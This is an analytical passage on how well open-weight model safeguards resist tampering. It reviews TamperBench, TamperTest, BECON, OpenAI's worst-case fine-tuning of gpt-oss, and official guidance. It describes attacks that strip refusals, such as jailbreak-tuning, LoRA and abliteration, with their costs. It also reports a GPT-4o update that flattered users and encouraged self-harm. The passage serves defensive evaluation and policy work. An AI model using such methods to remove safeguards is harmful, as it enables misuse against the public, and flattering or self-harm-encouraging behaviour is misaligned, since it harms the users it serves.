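The RepNoise, TAR and SpecDef papers each set the limits within which their own defense had to hold. In 2026, two groups tried to replace these separate limits with a common test. TamperBench searches for the most damaging settings of each attack on each model, and TamperTest tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout an attack. Both make defenses easier to compare, but both still limit the attacks. The paper on BECON, a newer defense, instead reports how its protection weakens as attacks get stronger, so readers can choose the limits themselves.

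### Forty tries for each attack

Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For those five, they used weights that the defenses' developers had published, which rules out the objection that the testers trained the defenses badly.

They ran nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an ordinary user might, and can weaken refusals by accident.
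- Three fine-tune it openly on harmful examples, one of them using French translations.
- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which in the February version mixed 2% harmful examples into harmless data and taught the model to comply with requests worded in a certain way.
- One leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

For eight of the attacks, they ran an automatic search of 40 trials on each of the 21 models, for a total of 6,720 trials. Each trial attacks the model with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and the search program uses the results to pick the next settings. They ran the ninth attack with fixed settings because a single run took about as much computation as a full search for one of the others. The ninth attack did relatively little damage to the larger models, but tuning might have made it stronger.

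TamperBench measures safety and usefulness separately. The safety score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model gives specific, convincing answers to harmful requests. The usefulness score comes from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For each attack, Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful trial that reduced usefulness by no more than 10%.

Relaxing that limit to 20% raised the harmfulness of several models by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. With no limit, the most harmful version of one defended model, ReFAT, scored 0% on MMLU-Pro, down from 40%.

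### A ranking that changed in the revision

In February, every model reached a harmfulness score of about 0.68 or more under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models when both used the same harmful data, so a defense that stops only full fine-tuning leaves attackers with an option that needs fewer computing resources and often works as well or better.

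In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues describe a defense called Triplet as often the most robust and the best at preserving ability. Triplet trains a model to process harmful prompts so similarly to one another that it can't answer them in detail. Averaged over the malicious attacks, it lowered harmfulness by 0.25 from the undefended model's 0.77, but under the worst attack it lowered it by only 0.01, from 0.88.

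Hossain and colleagues report the average partly because it reflects how much computation an attacker might spend before finding an attack that works. That is reasonable, but they estimated in February that a 40-trial search takes about three hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Searching all eight attacks would take about a day and cost roughly $50 at an assumed $2 an hour, so few attackers would have to settle for an average attack.

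TAR did better in the worst case, with harmfulness 0.21 below the undefended model's, and would look like the best choice on safety scores alone. However, it scored only about 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 44% for the undefended model and 10% for random guessing. The limit on lost usefulness doesn't reflect this low starting score, because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack.

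The team changed the attacks for the revised version, prepared for the KDD 2026 conference. Every fine-tuning attack now used 1,350 examples, whereas the February attacks with openly harmful English data had used 64, and the longest runs went from 512 steps to 1,024. Triplet, which the revision calls CRL, now tied with the undefended model at 0.85 in the worst case, and TAR's advantage shrank to 0.12. Triplet's average lead also became small, at 0.70 compared with 0.76 on one of the two automatic scorers. The extra data may not explain the whole difference, because the team changed several things at once. Still, Triplet's strong result in February depended on the benchmark's particular attacks and budget.

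Triplet's poor result doesn't refute its developers' claims either because, according to the revised paper, they designed it to withstand manipulated prompts and altered prompt representations, not fine-tuning. TamperBench can show which defense is best for a public release, but to decide whether a defense fell short of its stated limits, one also has to check what its developers claimed.

### What an automatic search can miss

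TamperBench's search only tunes known attacks. The nine it includes don't cover abliteration, which defeated SEAM, or adding layers to undo SpecDef. A defense that does well in TamperBench has therefore withstood a fairly short list of methods across a wide range of settings.

The usefulness test is also small, with 140 questions. A score of 44% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so chance can decide whether a trial passes the 10% limit. Asking the same questions before and after an attack removes some of this noise, but a lucky result becomes more likely over 40 trials.

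Defenses also have settings to tune. The team's own version of SDD, one of the self-destructing defenses, had little effect at the published learning rate, so they used a rate 40 times higher. This adds to the doubt about SDD's failure in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, who also trained SDD themselves. The revised TamperBench can search over a defense's settings, and the team ran 30 such trials each for Booster and a simplified version of TAR.

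### Safety times capability

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, measured models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, because measuring only before and after an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that collapses at step 50 from one that lasts until step 400. It tested eleven models with four kinds of attack data, adapted mainly from TAR's tests.

At each measurement, safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and add up the results over the attack:

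score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

total = ∫ score(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here t is the current step and T is the last one. The total, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of scores. Because the score is a product, a model that is safe but useless can't do well.

Suppose testers measure an invented defended model three times:

| Step | Safety | Capability | Score |
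|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

250 × (0.45 + 0.35)/2 + 250 × (0.35 + 0.20)/2 = 100 + 68.75 = 168.75

Dividing by 500 steps gives an average score of about 0.34. Dahlgren and Muhamed's published totals run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must have similarly divided by the length of the attack.

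Now compare this model with an undefended one that already knows the biology, so the attack changes nothing. Its safety stays at 0.50 and its capability at 0.60, for a constant score of 0.30. If the defended model's score stays at 0.20 after step 500, the result depends on when the testers stop:

| Attack stopped at step | Defended model | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
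| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The two models' order reverses at about step 688, although their curves are the same in every row. Choosing T still sets a budget, even though it no longer looks like one. TamperTest's 500 steps happen to match the example in TAR's final threat model.

### When a broken model counts as safe

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed, had the highest total of any defense in TamperTest, at 0.321. The undefended comparison model scored 0.316, but changing the batch size shifted that total by 0.022, more than four times LAT's lead. The comparison model was Llama 3.1, although LAT's developers had started from Llama 3. Phi-3-Mini, an undefended small model from Microsoft, had the highest total overall, at 0.358.

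TAR came last, with a total of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Over the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Random guessing would give a safety score of about 0.75. A score of 0.917 means TAR answered only about 8% of questions correctly, which suggests it often failed to give a valid answer. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in their revised tests, where TAR omitted the required answer letter in 22% of its responses. TamperTest counts such failures as safety, and TAR's total is low only because the benchmark multiplies safety by capability.

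Multiplying safety by capability also hides information. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.3 scores 0.27, as does one with a safety of 0.3 and a capability of 0.9, though the first is nearly useless to everyone and the second is what an attacker wants. Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish the two curves separately, and those are more informative than the combined score.

They argue that the total reflects the model more than the details of the attack, because rankings were similar across the four kinds of data and one model's total changed little with batch size. But they used only one learning rate. The re-tests of TAR and RepNoise showed that a defense that lasts 500 steps at one learning rate can fail within 70 at another.

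### BECON and protection that fades

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a paper from November, extend the idea behind SpecDef. The condition number, κ (kappa), is the highest curvature of the loss divided by the lowest. As with the formula behind SpecDef, the standard result suggests that a high κ slows training but doesn't guarantee it, so they derive a lower limit on how much error remains. For very low learning rates, it has this form after t steps:

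remaining error ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting error − G

The attacker's error is measured from the best achievable value, and G grows with the size of the gradients during training. A defender needs both a high κ and small gradients to keep the right side large. BECON therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests while flattening the loss on harmful answers near the released weights and increasing that loss's condition number.

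The formula also suggests why this can only delay an attack. If κ is 10,000, the first factor is 0.90 after 1,000 steps but only 0.37 after 10,000. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradients computed from all the data at once. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't meet these conditions, so the evidence for BECON has to come from experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, using LoRA. They varied the number of passes through the data and then, separately, the learning rate. These are the percentages of harmful answers after different numbers of passes:

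| Defense | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON resists short attacks far better than TAR and RepNoise, but after 100 passes all four defenses are within four points of one another. Raising the learning rate also weakens BECON. Its figure was about 1% at the two lowest rates, 34% at ten times the lowest and 55% at a hundred times. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

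That wording fits the data and leaves critics little to refute. Breaking BECON with 100 passes only reproduces the result in the last column. To contradict the results, a critic would have to reach 50% harmful answers in, say, five passes at the same learning rate.

The comparison is less favorable to BECON than it appears in the main text. The main tables compare BECON only with TAR and RepNoise. Booster appears in an appendix, where it does slightly better than BECON in five of the six columns above, but slightly worse at five of the six learning rates. Most of these figures also come from one random seed. RepNoise's result after 20 passes was 15.7% with one seed but 44.4% and 36.9% with two others, while BECON's stayed between 24% and 28%.

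The tables also have no row for an undefended model, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from the defenses. Nguyen and colleagues measured general ability before the attacks but not after, so some attacked models may be harmful but no longer competent.

They are less careful elsewhere in the paper. With BECON added to an unlearning method, the model's error rate on WMDP biology stayed at 74% after three passes of retraining, whereas it fell to 49% without BECON. They write that this "effectively prevents the knowledge recovery". But the error rate fell to 64% even with BECON in a second test that used just 60 retraining examples. They might have found the same gradual failure if they had tested longer attacks, as they did for harmful answers.

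### Publishing the cost of a break

BECON's tables come close to what one could call a cost-to-break curve. Instead of announcing that a defense resists 500 steps, developers would publish the following for every level of harm h:

C(h) = the lowest cost of any tested attack that raises harmfulness to h and leaves the model useful

Reading the table of passes this way gives the smallest tested number that reached each level:

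| Harmful answers | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 25% | 5 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 75 | 100 | 50 |

BECON ties for first at the 10% threshold, but RepNoise lasts longer at 25% and 50%, so the winner depends on the threshold. Small differences also matter, since BECON reaches 50% after 50 passes only because it scored 50.2%. A proper curve would need more measurements, several seeds and an undefended model for comparison.

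The main advantage of such curves is that developers couldn't make a defense look stronger by choosing a convenient limit. TAR's change from thousands of steps to hundreds would have mattered much less if the first version had shown results at both. Readers could also compare two defenses at the attack budget they care about, even if their developers had different attackers in mind.

Developers would still need a sensible unit for measuring the resources an attack takes. A pass through the attacker's data is even vaguer than a training step, because its length depends on how many examples the attacker has. The measure would also have to include failed runs and, for a model trained on filtered data, what it takes to obtain the material that was filtered out.

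A curve also covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. The minimum budget needed to break a defense can't be higher than the smallest that has worked so far, but it could be much lower, and a new method could suddenly lower the whole curve. Developers would have to say whether they were reporting the smallest successful budget they had found or promising that no smaller one would work, because a smaller one would disprove the promise but only require an update to the report. Combining TamperBench's search with BECON's range of budgets would make the report more reliable, but it still couldn't justify the promise.

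A curve also doesn't establish how expensive an attack must be for a defense to be adequate. It might show that a defense raises the price of removing a model's refusals from $3 to $300. That hundredfold increase might deter many people who were only curious, but hardly anyone seriously trying to build a weapon.

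## What attacker an open-weight release should assume

How hard a safeguard must be to remove depends on who might want to remove it and what they could do afterwards. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Its researchers assumed that a well-funded attacker would remove the safeguards, so they built the most dangerous version of the larger model they could and measured what it could do, instead of trying to show that the safeguards would survive.

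### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialized data. This attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for processor time but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a comparable model from scratch.

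The researchers had some advantages over such an attacker. They used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, along with private biology datasets, one of them created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They published only a general description of their method and kept the altered models private.

Even the lower end of this budget is far above what the defense papers tested. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about $100 of computation at the price assumed earlier, so $1 million would pay for about 10,000 attacks of that size.

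The upper end is close to the cost of the final training run for gpt-oss itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million to $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of the range could therefore pay for that run, but would still lack the expertise, the data and the money for the experiments that come before it.

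### What the altered models could do

Wallace and colleagues needed only further reinforcement learning and mild tuning to bring the model's refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general abilities.

They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking. For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for serious biological or cybersecurity risk. The four main biology tests came out as follows:

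| Test | Expert score | Altered model compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Lower | Lower |

The released model had scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. So for these questions, tampering turned a useless model into one that did better than the experts. It was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, which someone trying to make a weapon would also need to do. (The model card differs slightly from the paper here, giving o3 the top score on the second test as well.)

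SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model.

Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it finished three points below o3. It never carried out an entire attack without help in any of five simulated networks. The original model hadn't refused any of these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

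More attempts helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Failed attempts can therefore be a serious problem for an attacker using a model, even though they matter little when fine-tuning it.

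### From the tests to the release

OpenAI used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to what the company calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either biology or cybersecurity.

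No novice could have done this fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A threshold based on novices still makes sense for open weights, because an expert team can alter the model and then give it to novices.

The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. That answer depended partly on timing, because two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

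OpenAI was judging its own product, so it matters that outsiders examined the method. SecureBio, METR (an evaluation organization) and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined to rerun every test with better agent software (the programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks) because it expected little improvement. That is a little worrying, because in the hacking tests the model often failed at things such software can help with.

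Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out before training. But they also didn't fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look stronger relative to them than it really was. The test is therefore more convincing as a comparison between open models than as an upper limit on what gpt-oss could do.

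### Survival and the worst case

A defense paper asks whether a safety score stays above a threshold after every attack within a budget. OpenAI's question can be written with the same symbols:

worst case = the highest H(a(θ)) for any attack a in A with cost(a) ≤ B

Here H measures harmful capability. A developer then compares the worst case with the level of danger it is willing to accept.

OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving an attack. Stripping the refusals from gpt-oss in ten steps doesn't contradict it, because the company had already assumed that someone would remove them. To refute the conclusion, a critic would have to bring the model to High capability with no more than the assumed attacker's resources.

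Like the defense papers, OpenAI could test only a sample of attacks, so the worst case is at least as dangerous as the most dangerous version of the model its researchers built. Such a test can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but can only make it plausible that a model is safe enough.

The approach is also no longer enough once a model is so capable that its worst version would be too dangerous. The developer then has to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that lasts. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and they name tamper-resistant training, including TAR, among the methods developers might then need. But such a safeguard would have to withstand the same attacker with a seven-figure budget, not just 500 steps of fine-tuning. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability suggests that this may already be a practical problem.

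### What attackers gain from a public release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

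Attackers can therefore wait for better methods. When researchers described abliteration in 2024, it worked on models that were already public, and the developers could do nothing about existing copies. Computation may also get cheaper, and a newer AI model may help with the engineering. A developer's tests cover only attacks known by the release date, but the safeguard has to withstand later ones for as long as the model is worth misusing.

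Besides retrying on their own, attackers benefit from one another's attempts, because only one of them has to succeed and share the result. Suppose 10,000 people try to remove a safeguard, each has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and one in ten of those who succeed publishes the altered model. The chance that a stripped copy becomes public is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attackers would still probably fail against everyone, because an attacker who gets past it can post a copy of the model with the safeguard removed. Other people then need no skill, data or training budget, only a computer that can run the copy.

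People already share such copies in large numbers. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosting sites can delete copies that break their rules, but they struggle to identify them reliably, and deletion doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

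### What still limits an attacker

Attackers still have limits. Removing refusals takes little skill, but adding a dangerous ability takes much more. OpenAI's own researchers hardly improved the model's hacking ability, even with expert data and a very large budget.

Suitable data can cost far more than computation, as the estimates in *Deep Ignorance* suggested. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they are unsure how much of an obstacle the data would be.

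Hardware limits some people but few organizations. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Fine-tuning a model takes more hardware than running it, but attackers can rent what they don't own. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are harder to run and fine-tune.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. Someone planning a biological attack, for example, still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent. Controls on those materials may affect the risk more than any safeguard in the model.

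An attacker also may not need this particular model. If a rival model is nearly as good and easier to misuse, a strong safeguard on this one mostly leads the attacker to download the rival instead.

### How a rival model caps the value of a safeguard

Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model called A. With ordinary refusal training, an attacker could strip it for $200. A tamper-resistant safeguard would raise the price to $20,000. But another company has already released model B, which has no safeguards and is slightly less capable. An attacker could make B just as useful with $1,500 of extra training. As with a choice between attack methods, the price of misuse is that of the cheapest route. Training a new model would cost millions, so only the other two routes matter here:

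| Safeguard on A | Stripping A | Improving B | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | $200 | $1,500 | $200 |
| Tamper-resistant | $20,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Much stronger | $2,000,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The tamper-resistant safeguard makes A 100 times as expensive to strip but misuse only 7.5 times as expensive, and raising the cost of stripping another hundredfold would not make misuse any more expensive.

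Suppose 1,000 people would pay $200 to misuse the model. Of these, 700 would pay no more than $1,000, another 250 up to $10,000, and the remaining 50 more than $20,000. The safeguard on A stops 700 people, and would stop 950 if B didn't exist. The last 50 aren't deterred either way, and if any of them posts a copy of A with the safeguard removed, misuse will cost almost nothing for all 1,000.

By OpenAI's account, existing open models came close to the altered gpt-oss on most biology tests. If so, even a perfect safeguard would have kept little from an attacker. A safeguard matters more on a model that is clearly ahead of the other open ones, at least until they catch up.

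This reasoning can also become an excuse. Each developer can point to the others' unprotected models and conclude that its own safeguards would achieve little, even though safeguards on all the models could make misuse considerably harder. Small advances also add up. If ten developers each release a model that scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but open models will have gained 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds to existing models.

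### Casual misuse and catastrophe

Which attacker a developer should assume depends on the harm they want to prevent. For harms such as scams, harassment and fake nude images, the total damage grows with the number of people who cause it. A safeguard that deters 700 of 1,000 roughly similar offenders prevents about 70% of the damage, and developers don't have to show that it would stop the other 300. For these harms, they can assume an attacker with a finite budget, as long as that budget exceeds what such offenders would spend and copies with the safeguard removed are hard to find. The second condition is usually harder to meet.

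A single successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 20 groups each have a 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Deterring 1,000 curious hobbyists would barely change this figure, because hardly any of them would have carried out an attack. For this reason, some researchers hold that only worst-case claims matter for weapons, and Rosati and colleagues recommended SpecDef for accidents but not for security against determined attackers.

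But this position goes too far if it means that added cost is worthless. If removing a safeguard cost enough to stop ten of the 20 groups, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from about 18% to about 10%. That would be a large benefit, even though the other ten could still remove it. Current defenses add a cost of a few hundred dollars, or even $20,000, which would probably not stop any of the groups.

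Assuming an attacker without any limits isn't useful either, because no safeguard on a public release would hold back a government that can train its own model without safeguards. The strongest attacker worth planning for is one for whom the release still makes a difference. OpenAI's imagined attacker is a reasonable attempt to describe this group, and SpecDef's developers set a similar limit. For a model with dangerous abilities, I think a developer should assume a skilled team that has a budget in the millions, takes as long as it needs, picks whichever method works best and may publish the result.

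Current tests fall furthest short in the tampering methods they use. Casper and colleagues want developers to test with the full range of tampering. Besides fine-tuning, this includes deleting weights, merging several models, storing the weights less precisely, and distillation. Researchers have found that such changes can weaken a model's safety, but they haven't tried them systematically against tamper-resistant defenses. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that happen to pass.

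Nobody yet knows which of these tests are redundant, but the purpose of the testing can narrow the list. Once OpenAI's researchers had brought refusals close to zero, they would have learned little from trying five more ways of removing them, but might have learned a good deal from more training on the filtered biology documents. For a developer who claims that refusals will survive, trying more ways of removing them would take priority over more biology training.

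### What official guidance asks developers to assume

In the United States, the most detailed official text is *Managing Misuse Risk* (NIST AI 800-1), a set of voluntary best practices from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. NIST released the second draft in January 2025. The Institute asks developers to list the people who might misuse a model, such as criminal organizations or states, and to estimate their motives, resources and number, but it doesn't prescribe an attacker.

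Several of its recommendations fit open weights. When developers measure a model's dangerous abilities, they should get the best possible performance out of it, including by fine-tuning it. When they hire a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards, they should compare its skills, money and time with those of a real attacker, and make its task easier if it has less. They should also consider attackers who have the weights.

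The Institute also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers may learn new ways to alter a model or get around its safeguards after the release. It warns that once weights are widely available, a developer has very few ways to undo the release or prevent further changes. These recommendations are close to OpenAI's approach. A test limited to 500 steps would fit them only if the developer could explain why a real attacker would stop there.

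The draft may never become final. Comments closed in March 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed it as under consultation in December 2025.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is final and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and it lists fine-tuning attacks as an example. The robustness required depends on how the company releases the model, so a model with public weights should need stronger safeguards than one on private servers.

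Signatories also have to leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and people who disable its safeguards. The chapter lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a possible source of risk.

The chapter describes in detail only attackers who try to steal weights, not those who tamper with them after release. One such attacker, which companies must guard against until they make the weights public, is a group with roughly the abilities of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend. The same group would be a sensible minimum for an open-weight release to assume. It would not have to steal the weights, so it could spend the whole sum on altering the model.

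The code may also require a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable to take measures such as withdrawing or recalling the model. A company can't recall copies of an open model, so it has to do nearly all the work of meeting the code before publication.

The code's reach is also limited. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and IBM among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have released some of the best-known open-weight models. Companies that haven't signed must show in another way that they meet any AI Act requirements that apply to them.

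### What developers have published

OpenAI's test was unusual. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one from each organization. The documentation reported tampering tests for gpt-oss but not for the other nine, which included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. None of the ten sets of documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance, though six described some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data.

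When a company doesn't report its tests, outsiders can't check which attacker it considered, if any. The company may still have run tests, as Casper and colleagues point out.

The survey ends in October 2025, so it can't show whether any developer followed OpenAI's example in 2026. According to Maier, Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not include any fine-tuning tests.
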